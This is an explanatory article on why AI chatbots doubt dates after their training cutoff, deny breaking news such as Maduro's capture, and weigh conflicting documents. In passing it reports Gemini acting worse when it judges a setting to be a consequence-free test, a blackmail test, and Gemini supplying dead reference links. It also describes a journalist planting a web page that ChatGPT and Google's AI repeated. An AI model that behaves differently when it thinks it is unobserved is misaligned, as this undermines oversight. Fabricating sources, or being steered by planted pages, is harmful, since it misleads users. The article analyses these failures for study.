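The two come apart when the model has to act. Imagine an agent that could finish a task sooner by deleting some records. It gains $b$ from the time saved in either case, and deleting the records does harm $c$ only if they are real. An agent that maximises expected value would delete them when

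$$b > p\,c.$$

If the harm is ten times the gain, the agent should delete the records only if $p$ is below 10%. A model that is 95% sure the situation is real would leave them alone, and one that is 5% sure would delete them, even though both would name the same Secretary of War. These numbers are invented, but Gemini has behaved in a related way in tests. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini can take undesired actions even when it reasons that the environment is contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes makes such actions more frequent. Gemini often treated the environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along.

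The environment in those tests really was artificial. A model that mistakes the real 2026 for a simulation could treat real work the same way, but it had no chance to do any damage when answering Kaufman's questions. He observed that the model wasted time gathering information and building elaborate scenarios to explain it.

*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a more practical problem. Its author was using Gemini in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to convert a website to another format. Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war, but every link it supplied led to a missing page. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. When the same user asked Gemini on its own website, it found current, working links. Language models also invent references for other reasons, so the wrong year may not have caused this failure, but a model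 that treats recent events as fiction may be less likely to look for real articles about them.

Mistakes about dates don't always involve disbelief. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (January 2026) reported that the AI summaries in Google's search engine denied that 2027 was next year, even while giving the current year as 2026. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with the same wrong answer but corrected it within the same reply. These systems used the right date but got the arithmetic wrong. Gemini 3 answered correctly, but given Kaufman's traces, that is only weak evidence that it accepted the date.

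### Swapping the answers a model learns from

An experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, suggests that a lack of training data from 2026 is not enough to explain why the models doubted the date. The team published the experiment in 2026 as an informal research update.

The researchers measured what they call date confusion with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. A second model read the reasoning and summary in each response and flagged any scepticism that it was really 2026. The score was the percentage of responses flagged. This method can detect the kind of hidden doubt that Kaufman found, and the task itself does not call for doubt, since a model can summarise a document without deciding whether it is genuine. Google DeepMind does not say whether the prompts also stated today's date. If they did not,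 some caution about a document from an unfamiliar year would be easier to defend than doubting a date in the system prompt.

The team already had a reason to look at supervised fine-tuning. In its previous update, it had used Google's own examples to fine-tune versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. It left out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful responses. The resulting models scored much like the released ones on a range of safety tests. The team did not claim the same of other companies' models.

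For the new experiment, the researchers again started with a pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash. They drew 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, and made four training sets with the same prompts but different answers. One set used Olmo's published answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The researchers generated answers for the other three sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

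| Answers used to train Gemini 3 Flash | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Persisted |
| Olmo's published answers | Did not persist |
| Kimi K2.5 | Did not persist |
| GLM 5.1 | Did not persist |

All four versions had the same pre-training, and so the same gaps in their knowledge. They also received the same prompts, and only the answers differed. A model with no knowledge of 2026 can therefore learn to summarise a document from that year without objecting to it.

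Models trained on answers from a model that doubted the date more were generally more doubtful themselves, though consistently less so than the model that wrote the answers. The researchers also tried random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's answers. Date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share, so it did not depend on a few unusual examples that a random mixture would either include or miss.

### Replacing works better than deleting

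If Gemini's answers pass on the doubt, a developer might try to remove the answers most likely to contain it. The researchers used a grading model to find all 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. They then trained Gemini 3 Flash on four combinations.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
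| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Gemini's | Almost the same as with Gemini's answers throughout |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Olmo's | Almost the same as with Olmo's answers throughout |

The second and third rows matter most to a developer. In both, the model learns from all of Gemini's answers except the 734 that mention dates. Replacing those answers removed the doubt, but deleting them barely changed it.

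The replacements probably worked because they gave the model hundreds of examples of an assistant dealing with a date without questioning it. Deletion leaves the model without such examples, so it has to generalise from the other answers, and something in those answers makes it doubt the date again. Google DeepMind does not know what that is. The remaining answers may contain mild doubts that the grading model missed. Or the model may infer from thousands of answers what kind of assistant would write them, then adopt that assistant's other habits, including its doubts about dates.

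The researchers could rule out subliminal learning as an explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. This normally requires both models to start training from the same initial weights, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

Training is also unlikely to switch on a single "Gemini" character with all its traits at once. The team also tested whether models expressed distress after repeated criticism and whether they resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Blackmail, like date disbelief, depended largely on the source of the answers. Distress fell when the researchers switched from Google's prompts to Olmo's, but it barely changed with the source of the answers. A single inherited character should have affected all three behaviours in the same way.

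Google DeepMind presented the results as preliminary, and every variant used the same base model and at most 10,000 examples. The team chose its groups of prompts by guessing what might matter, so a different selection might have revealed another equally influential group. Gemini may also be less unusual than the comparison suggests. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post described quick tests of two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. The Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader gave no figures, and Google DeepMind had not released the 800 prompts.

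### Suspicion, imitation or caution

Some of Gemini's traces mention tests, which suggests that training has made the model suspicious of them. Developers do test models in invented situations, so a model with no suspicion at all would be naive. But a date after the cutoff is a poor reason for it. Let $L$ mean that the current date given in a prompt falls after the model's cutoff. The likelihood ratio is then

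$$\frac{P(L \mid \text{test})}{P(L \mid \text{real use})}.$$

In real use, a correct date always falls after the model's training cutoff, so the probability of seeing such a date is close to 1. The probability of seeing one in a test cannot be more than 1, so a date after the cutoff can be at most slightly more likely in a test than in real use. Gemini 3 Pro took the date of 12 February 2026 as a sign of a test, even though nearly every real conversation also has a date after the cutoff.

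The content of the news can be a better reason for suspicion, because a test designer may invent dramatic events. But a model should expect a year of real news to include several events that would have seemed far-fetched to it beforehand.

The swapping experiment gives some evidence that a general suspicion of tests was not the cause. The researchers swapped or deleted a group of 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation, more than three times the number of prompts with dates. This changed date disbelief no more than one would expect from the share of Gemini answers in the mixture. If the model learned to doubt dates mainly by learning to suspect simulations, changing this group should have had a larger effect. However, the grading model may have applied the simulation label too broadly, since almost a quarter of a general set of prompts received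 it, which is surprisingly many.

The traces can also be read differently. The model may first find the date implausible and then look for an explanation. When Kaufman asked about surprising events, the model considered a test as only one of several possibilities, along with a wrong clock and a request for predictions. Its suspicion of tests may then result from its disbelief of the date. That suspicion could still do harm by giving the model a reason to reject later evidence, since almost any article or search result could be part of a test.

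Imitation has the strongest experimental support. Google DeepMind concludes that date disbelief in Gemini comes largely from the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. That would fit the reports about Gemini 2.5 if Google trained later Gemini models on answers from earlier ones. It does not explain how the first model came to doubt the date. Reinforcement learning could have caused this, even though later models did not need it to learn the same behavior.

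The habit could also have come from training on older models' answers that were correct when written. For example, a model could correctly say in 2024 that 2026 was in the future, but a new model trained on that answer would learn a statement that will be false by the time most people use the model. In OLMo 2, the years in the fine-tuning examples largely determined which year the model stated, so a similar effect in Gemini is plausible, though nobody has shown that it occurred.

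A more charitable explanation is that Gemini was being careful with claims it could not check. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the behaviour was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a document or web page to take control of a model. Such attacks often rely on convincing the model of something strange about its situation. No one has tested this in Gemini, but it could explain why the model distrusted both Karpathy's articles and Kaufman's search results.

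Some of Gemini's doubt was reasonable. Without search, it could not confirm that a particular article was real, and it could have told Karpathy so. Instead, it claimed to know that the article was fake. It was also wrong to doubt that time had passed. A stranger may well be lying about a merger or an assassination, but a model is always used some time after its training data ends, and the only uncertainty is how long after.

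### Teaching a model that time has passed

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that Gemini may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by claiming that crabs are fictional. It recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the current session. This may well produce the right answer, but it would work just as well for the false claim about crabs, because it tells the model to work within the text without giving it a reason to think the text is true.

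A more direct approach is to give the model both the current date and its knowledge cutoff. Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces a template for Gemini 3 Flash, which it attributes to Google, that states that the year is 2026 and that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. From this, the model can work out that it has missed at least eleven months of news. It may still draw the wrong conclusion from the gap, like the Llama models that refused ordinary questions when Zahran and colleagues gave them strange dates.

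Another commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposed that developers address the problem by including in training a document about what it is like to be an AI model. The document would explain that the model's knowledge will one day be months out of date, and that search results will then surprise it as much as they would someone who had spent those months in a cave. The commenter also suggested preparing several LoRAs (small sets of additional weights that developers can attach to a finished model) for different periods and switching to a new one each month.

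Neither idea appears to have been tested directly, but Google DeepMind's result favours the first. Deleting the examples that mentioned dates did not help, but replacing them with good examples did, and a document or set of conversations about the passage of time would supply such examples. The lesson that "more time has passed than your training data suggests" would also stay true for as long as anyone uses the model, whereas "it is now March 2026" would be wrong in April. Monthly LoRAs would stay correct only if the developer kept replacing them, and a date in the system prompt gives the model the same information with less work, once the model accepts it.

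It is unclear how much of this Google has done. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the experiment, still doubted the current date, more so than the Flash model trained on its answers. The results do not cover models Google released later.

Any such training would need to treat the current date separately from claims about recent events. If developers reward a model for accepting whatever it is told about the time after its cutoff, it may stop doubting the year but also become ready to believe any false report with a recent date. The model should be almost certain that a great deal has happened that it doesn't know about, but it should still accept a claim about a particular event only on good evidence.

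## Chatbots and breaking news

A chatbot that can search the web does not depend on its users for news, because it can look for reports itself. In January 2026, two such chatbots nevertheless denied one of the biggest news stories of the year.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." According to Barrett's account, quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT then suggested that the user had been confused by sensational headlines or social media misinformation, or had mistaken sanctions and criminal charges for military action.

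Perplexity, a search service that uses language models to write its answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise. It said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's Gemini answered correctly. Meta's assistant had made a similar mistake in July 2024, when it told some users that the shooting of Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania had not happened.

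*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour for systems with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), written at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. When reporters at the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, ChatGPT cited news reports of the capture but treated them as speculation.

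| Who asked, and when | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, hours after the raid | Denied it | Denied it | Correct | Correct |
| Marcus, a couple of hours later | Apparently correct | – | – | – |
| Republic World, by 5 January | Cited reports but doubted them | Correct | Correct | – |
| CJR, 5 January | Correct | – | – | – |

(A dash means that the tester reported no result.)

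CJR reasons that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so old training data can't explain why one answer was wrong and the other right. It concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. The first part is sound, but a single correct answer two days later could also mean that OpenAI had fixed something or that far more articles were available by then. Republic World's result also suggests that failing to search was not the only problem, since ChatGPT had the reports and still cast doubt on them.

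CJR is too generous in calling Perplexity's reply technically accurate because of the words "as of late 2025". Those words apply only to the statement that Maduro held office. The reply also said, without giving a date, that there had been no invasion, which was false.

### From a question to a current answer

For a chatbot to report an event from after its cutoff, it has to search, the search has to return a page about the event, and the model has to accept that page over its stored knowledge. The probability of a current answer is therefore

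$$P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{current page} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{accepts it} \mid \text{current page}).$$

Because failures at each step add up, a chatbot that succeeds 95% of the time at each of three steps will give a current answer only 86% of the time.

Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching costs money and makes the user wait. According to CJR, an automated router decides when to search, using signals from the question and its context, and companies do not disclose how their routers work. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore spent less computation on the question, so its answer may have relied on old data.

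A model that helps decide whether to search has to judge whether the answer might have changed, using stored knowledge that may itself be out of date. If its knowledge ends in 2024, a question about the capture of Maduro may seem to have a false premise and to need a correction more than a search.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how often its models searched when asked about the 2026 US midterm elections. The company wrote more than 200 questions, each in three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 searched in response to 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95%. These rates are high, but it may have been easy to tell that the questions needed a search. Anthropic's three examples all mention the 2026 midterms, and one asks about the "current" field of candidates. The question about lead in factory workers' blood that Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama contained no such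 hint. The figures also don't measure how many answers were right.

When a chatbot searches the web, the model usually writes the search terms. The software sends them to a search engine and copies extracts from the top results into the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A model that adds the wrong year to its search, as Cursor's agent did, will get old pages. In the first hours after an event, even a good search has to find a few new reports among years of older articles, such as those that describe Maduro as president.

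At the third step, the model has the right page and must evaluate it. ChatGPT seems to have failed at this step when Republic World tested it, as Gemini did when it called Karpathy's genuine articles fakes. Experimenters can study this step separately by giving a model a document instead of having it search.

A failure at any of these steps leaves the chatbot without the news, but it doesn't have to deny the news. ChatGPT could have answered that it had no information about January 2026. The raid happened more than a year after its cutoff, so its lack of information about it was not evidence that the story was false. The denial was a separate mistake, and probably a more harmful one. Users who read "I don't know" will look elsewhere, but being told that the story is misinformation may make them stop believing accurate reports.

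### Whether the architecture is to blame

Marcus thinks the problem goes deeper than a bad decision about when to search. He told Barrett that "pure" language models are inevitably stuck in the past and deeply limited in their ability to reason and search. In his view, they correlate words from their training data but have no stable model of the world that they can revise, and developers add everything else on top with mixed results. He expects companies to keep fixing individual errors as they are discovered, without fixing the underlying cause.

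Part of this is true, since no language model can know of a new event until someone supplies the information. But that limit applies to all four systems Barrett tested, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, got the answer right. Neither had training data from January 2026, so they must have got the news from outside their weights, presumably by searching. The architecture can explain why a chatbot needs to search, but it can't by itself explain why ChatGPT denied the raid and Claude did not.

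Marcus could reasonably reply that two correct answers to one question prove little, and that unreliable additions will sometimes work. ChatGPT's results do vary in a way that answers from a single well-informed model of the world would not. But if he treats a wrong answer as evidence of the flaw and a right one as evidence of a patch, it is hard to see what result would count against his view. He inferred from a few tries of his own that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem, but a router that searches only some of the time would have produced the same results.

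A fairer test of his claim would be to ask chatbots repeatedly about each of many recent events. If the architecture is at fault, the errors should persist in all systems as developers improve their search tools. If the routing is at fault, the errors should become rarer, and some companies' systems should do much better than others. Barrett's comparison fits the second pattern, but it covers only one event.

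### Writing facts into the system prompt

A developer can bypass the search by writing a fact into the system prompt. Anthropic has done this at least twice. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks changes to Anthropic's system prompts, notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic is the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

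The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's training cutoff and its knowledge of Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election.

If he is right, the model rejected a true claim partly because it resembled a famous false one. The same thing may have contributed to the Maduro denials, since ChatGPT and Perplexity both blamed misinformation. Training a model to resist false claims on a subject could make it harder to convince it when something similar really happens.

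Anthropic removed the statement about Trump from the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Willison attributes the removal to the new model's later cutoff, January 2026. A cutoff that late isn't necessary for leaving the statement out, since Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) shows no such statement in the prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which came out twelve days after Opus 4.6 and has a cutoff of August 2025.

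The newest version, dated 9 November 2026, appears in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). It doesn't give the result of the 2024 presidential election, nor that of the midterm elections that took place six days before its date. Instead, it gives Claude a general policy for anything after its cutoff at the end of May 2026:

- Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from today's date, which the software fills in.
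- When asked about current officeholders and other news, it should give the latest information it has, add that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search.
- It should neither confirm nor deny a claim about later events if it cannot check the claim by searching.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains nearly the same policy, with a cutoff of June 2026. If ChatGPT had followed such a policy on 3 January, it would have told Barrett it could not say whether the raid had happened. This answer would have been less helpful than the correct one, but not false.

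Taken literally, the third instruction would make a model too cautious. A person from May 2026 would not know who won the midterms in November, but would be almost certain that they took place. A report of a scheduled event is more credible than a report of a surprise invasion, but a model told to "neither confirm nor deny" would treat the two alike. Anthropic's first instruction, to answer as an informed person from the past, allows the model to distinguish between them. It also tells the model that time has passed without requiring it to trust any particular claim.

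The Opus 5 prompt also includes one piece of news from after the cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The prompt gives the dates, links to Anthropic's statement and explains that Claude knows of these events only from this notice because they happened after its training data ended. Under the prompt, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked and search for later developments when it can. Willison (2026) had already quoted the notice in August.

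The notice addresses much of what went wrong in the earlier cases. If told that the government had forced an AI company to withdraw its newest models, many models would treat the story as fiction or a test. Anthropic explains to Claude why it has no memory of the event and gives it a source to refer users to. Google Cloud's recommended prompt for Gemini includes no such explanation.

Writing facts into prompts works only for a small number of facts. The company has to predict which events users will ask about and which of those the model will deny, and nobody could have written a notice about Maduro before the raid. The facts can also change again. If Anthropic had left "Trump is the current president" in place for years, it would eventually have given Claude outdated information with the authority of the system prompt.

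The notices also reach only some users. Anthropic says the prompts apply to its website and apps but not to its API. Other companies use the API to build products on Claude, and they have to supply their own facts.

The published prompts also don't contain everything that Claude receives. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt did not mention. It replied that its context also held other instructions, including guidelines for web search. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one would explain where its information about the tool came from. If it is correct, outsiders can read Anthropic's policy for when Claude does not search, but not its rules for when Claude should search.

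### An invented hot-dog contest

Early in 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a chatbot can also accept what it finds too readily. He had heard that people could change AI tools' answers by publishing an article on their own websites. As he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. The post claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists, cited the results of a recent South Dakota contest that he had made up, and ranked him first.

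Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating Germain's claims to people who asked about the subject. According to the full title of his article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the hack took 20 minutes.

The systems completed all three steps, as they searched, found a recent page and used it in their answers. No model has stored knowledge of which technology journalists eat the most hot dogs, so the page also had nothing to override. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show practically no searches for the topic, which makes it easy for a single page to dominate.

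The systems failed to weigh the source. Anyone can publish a ranking with themselves at the top, whether or not they have won anything, so the likelihood ratio of such a page is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's mind. A careful chatbot could still have mentioned the contest and added that the only source was the winner's own website.

The harm in this case is slight, but a seller of medicines or financial products could use the same method. According to Germain's tip, people were already doing this all over the internet.

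Developers cannot correct both failures by making models more or less trusting in general. A model that trusts search results more would be less likely to deny the capture of Maduro but more likely to believe in the hot-dog contest, and one that trusts them less would do the reverse. The evidence for the raid was stronger, because several large news organisations with reputations to lose had reported it by the time Barrett asked, while only one person, with a stake in the story, had reported the contest. A model that checks who is reporting a claim, and whether the reports are independent, could get both right.

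### Thirty false narratives

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a broader test, from August 2026, of how chatbots deal with false claims on the web. The American broadcaster and researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The stories all first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines, and NPR judged the results with the help of NewsGuard's fact-checks.

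Many of the questions assumed the false story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All of the chatbots said the premise was wrong. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. This attention to sources was missing in the hot-dog case.

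NPR counted how often a tool debunked the false story and how often it failed to challenge the story in any way, for example by repeating it as true. Ordinary search results can't debunk anything by themselves, so NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page gave only false information.

| Tool | Debunked the story | Failed to challenge it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | About three quarters of the time on average | Less often than ordinary search results |
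| AI summaries above search results, taken together | More than half of the time, but less often than chatbots | More often than ordinary search results |
| Google's AI Overview | Most of the time | – |
| DuckDuckGo's summaries | Between Google's and Bing's | – |
| Microsoft Bing's summaries | Less than half of the time | – |

The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search, even though search was graded leniently. A page of search results passed if it contained a single accurate link, even one that few people would click on. Avoiding state-controlled and state-aligned sites does not seem to explain the chatbots' success, because they cited such sites about as often as those sites appeared in the ordinary search results.

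Thirty questions are too few to rank the chatbots precisely. If one chatbot debunked 75% of them, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 87%, assuming the questions are a random sample of false stories. There is even less evidence for Bing, which showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. Google's AI Overview appeared for all but three.

The stories were also between a few weeks and eight months old, and NewsGuard had already checked them. The chatbots could probably find an accurate page in most cases, which was not true of Germain's contest. The test therefore shows how chatbots handle false stories that others have already exposed, but not how they would handle one in its first hours, which is when Barrett asked about Maduro.

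The testers asked only in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese, so the results may be worse in other languages. But Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that when only a Turkish source had debunked a conspiracy theory, the chatbot found the source and summarised it for him. He recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, which he says usually improves the answer.

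Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Google is right that the failure rate on questions designed to mislead doesn't show how often answers fail in everyday use. But rare questions matter, because a topic that few people write about is easier to fill with false pages.

After the test, Google updated some answers, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent to Microsoft. This gives some support to Marcus's claim that companies repair individual errors. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore partly measure those repairs.

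The main weakness of the design is that every question rested on a false story, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising claim would have received a perfect score. Perplexity's reply to Barrett, which dismissed the premise and blamed misinformation, would have counted as a success if the capture of Maduro had been Russian propaganda. To find out whether chatbots can tell true news from false, a tester would need to add an equal number of surprising true stories and count how often the chatbots wrongly deny them.

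## Giving a model a document about a fact that has changed

NPR's test used only false stories. Other experiments give a model both true and false documents and count how often it adopts the answer in each.

Since at least 2021, researchers have studied knowledge conflicts, in which a document contradicts what a model learned in training. Their early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Why the early studies disagreed

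Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in 1917. When asked whom the country had fought, the model still answered "Germany". Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, made the same kind of swap in every passage a system had retrieved, up to 100 at a time, and found that the system nearly always followed the passages. Of the answers that matched either the original or the replacement, 27% matched the original in the earlier study and 3.6% did in the later one.

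Both can be right, because a model learns from its training how far to trust a passage. Longpre and colleagues trained with a single retrieved passage, which Chen and colleagues estimate contains the right answer at most half of the time, so a model trained that way does well to rely on its memory. With 100 passages, the answer was present for almost 90% of questions, so copying from them worked well. The number of passages the model saw when answering mattered much less. When Chen and colleagues gave only one passage to a system trained on 100, the original answer's share, counted in the same way, was just 1.5%. Consistent with this, Longpre and colleagues had found that their models relied more on memory when trained with a worse search system.

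Models may also have rejected the altered passages because the changes made them incoherent, as changing only the word "Germany" would do to a history of the First World War. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) summarises this argument and reports that researchers in later experiments therefore had language models write whole passages supporting the false answer.

### A baseball player's team and birthplace

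Even a well-written false passage tests only whether a model resists falsehoods. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) also tested models on facts that really had changed. From Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, they collected about 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 (an appendix counts 2,350), mostly about sports teams, public offices and awards. They also collected a similar number of facts that should stay the same, such as birthplaces and parents. Seven of the eight models they tested had cutoffs before 2025.

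The running example is the baseball player Juan Soto, who was born in Santo Domingo and joined the New York Mets in 2025. A model whose training data ends before then will associate him with another club, but it may well have learned his birthplace.

For every fact, the researchers used Qwen-3-14B to generate a similar but wrong answer, such as the Chicago White Sox or Havana, and three or four sentences confidently stating it. The same model also paraphrased Wikipedia to write a true paragraph of about the same length. This kept differences in style small, so a model reading the paragraphs could not easily use style to identify the false ones.

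The prompt asked each model what it believed to be true. It told the model to judge whether the paragraph was trustworthy, to consider whether it conflicted with what the model knew, and not to use it just because it was there. A model that gave the paragraph's answer was therefore doing more than extracting it from the text.

### Why it matters whether a fact can change

Wallat and colleagues wanted to know whether models use mutability, the likelihood that a fact of a given kind will change, to decide when to believe a document. A short calculation shows why they should. Let $c$ be the probability that the model's remembered answer is wrong today, and $r$ the share of documents of this sort that are right. Suppose also that a wrong document never happens to repeat the remembered answer. When a document contradicts the model's memory, the odds that the document is right are then

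$$\frac{c\,r}{1-r}.$$

The numerator covers the cases in which the memory is wrong and the document right. The denominator covers all wrong documents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of players change teams each year and the model's knowledge is 18 months old. The chance that Soto has moved is then $1 - 0.75^{1.5}$, or about 35%. If nine in ten such documents are right, the odds that he now plays for the Mets are about 3 to 1, a probability of 76%. His birthplace cannot have changed, so $c$ is only the chance that the model learned it wrongly, perhaps 1%. If the same source claimed that he was born in Havana, it would have about an 8% chance of being right.

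A model that reasons this way should accept the claim about the Mets and reject the one about Havana. It will also accept the claim about the White Sox, because $c$ and $r$ are the same for both teams, and it would need another source to tell which team's claim is true. If the source is so good that 99 in 100 such documents are right, the model should no longer reject the claim about Havana, which is then about as likely to be true as false.

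### How often the models went along

The table shows the share of answers from a small Alibaba model and a larger OpenAI model that matched the document. The Soto examples represent all the facts of each kind.

| Document | Sensible response | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto plays for the Mets (true) | Accept | 80.5% | 63.7% |
| Soto plays for the White Sox (false) | Mutability can't settle it | 86.2% | 60.6% |
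| Soto was born in Santo Domingo (true) | Accept | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Soto was born in Havana (false) | Reject if the birthplace is known | 87.2% | 57.8% |

Qwen-3-8B accepted true changes 80.5% of the time (first row), but it accepted false documents even more often, so most of that success comes from believing nearly everything. GPT-OSS-120B was more sceptical of both true and false documents. It rejected far more false birthplaces, but it also missed more true changes.

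Either model's agreement with a document is weak evidence that the document is right. GPT-OSS-120B adopted a true change 1.05 times as often as a false one. By Bayes' rule, a user who was 50% confident in a document would become about 51% confident after seeing the model agree with it.

When given a document about a true change, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the answer it had given without a document 19% of the time. At least one in six of its answers gave neither the new fact nor its earlier answer. Some of these may be refusals, which do less harm than outdated answers.

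Wallat and colleagues observe that larger models rely on their memory more often, but size is probably not the whole reason. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, accepted 58.6% of false documents about stable facts, while Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, accepted 81.2%. The way OpenAI trained its two models may matter more than their size.

### Counting only the facts a model knew

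These figures overstate how gullible the models are, because a model can reject a false birthplace only if it has learned the true one. Without a document, GPT-OSS-120B answered 57% of the questions about stable facts correctly, and Qwen-3-8B answered 43%. If a model hasn't learned where a minor politician comes from, it is reasonable for it to accept an encyclopedic paragraph that conflicts with nothing it has learned.

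Wallat and colleagues write that knowing the answer beforehand had little effect on whether models accepted a document. Their breakdown supports this for Google's small Gemma 3 4B, but not for the OpenAI models.

| Model | Accepted a false document about a stable fact it knew | About one it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 77.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.2% | 74.5% |
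| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.0% | 77.4% |

A fairer comparison is between birthplaces the model knows and new teams it could not name by itself. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 43% of the false claims about the birthplaces and 61% of the true claims about the teams. This 18-point gap is in the right direction, but much smaller than one would want from a model that knows Soto's birthplace. For Qwen-3-8B, the gap was about two points.

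The data also does not separate the two kinds of fact cleanly. The stable set includes political parties, religions and citizenships, which people can change. When the researchers had Qwen-3-14B rate how changeable each fact was, it put about 18% of the stable facts in the more changeable half of its scale and about 19% of the changed facts in the less changeable half. Awards, which make up almost a fifth of the changed facts, are a particular problem. Someone who wins a new award keeps the old ones, so a model that names an earlier award is still correct, even if the scoring counts its answer as a miss.

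### Reasoning about change

Six of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wallat and colleagues used Qwen-3-14B to check whether this reasoning used the fact's mutability to settle the conflict, for instance by arguing that players often move. Qwen's judgments matched a human reader's on 94% of a sample of 50 reasoning traces.

Such reasoning appeared in 3 to 36% of traces about changed facts, depending on the model, and in at most 1.3% of those about stable facts. It was about as common for false documents as for true ones. Its rarity for stable facts counts against the models less than it seems to, because a model that remembers Santo Domingo as someone's birthplace can reject Havana on that ground alone, without noting that birthplaces don't change.

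The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. The first stated today's date and the model's cutoff date. The second kept those dates and also asked the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. For facts that had changed, the second addition raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces that considered mutability from 20% to about 60%. The next table shows how often each OpenAI model gave the document's answer.

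| Model and document | Ordinary prompt | With dates | With dates and a request to consider change |
|---|---|---|---|
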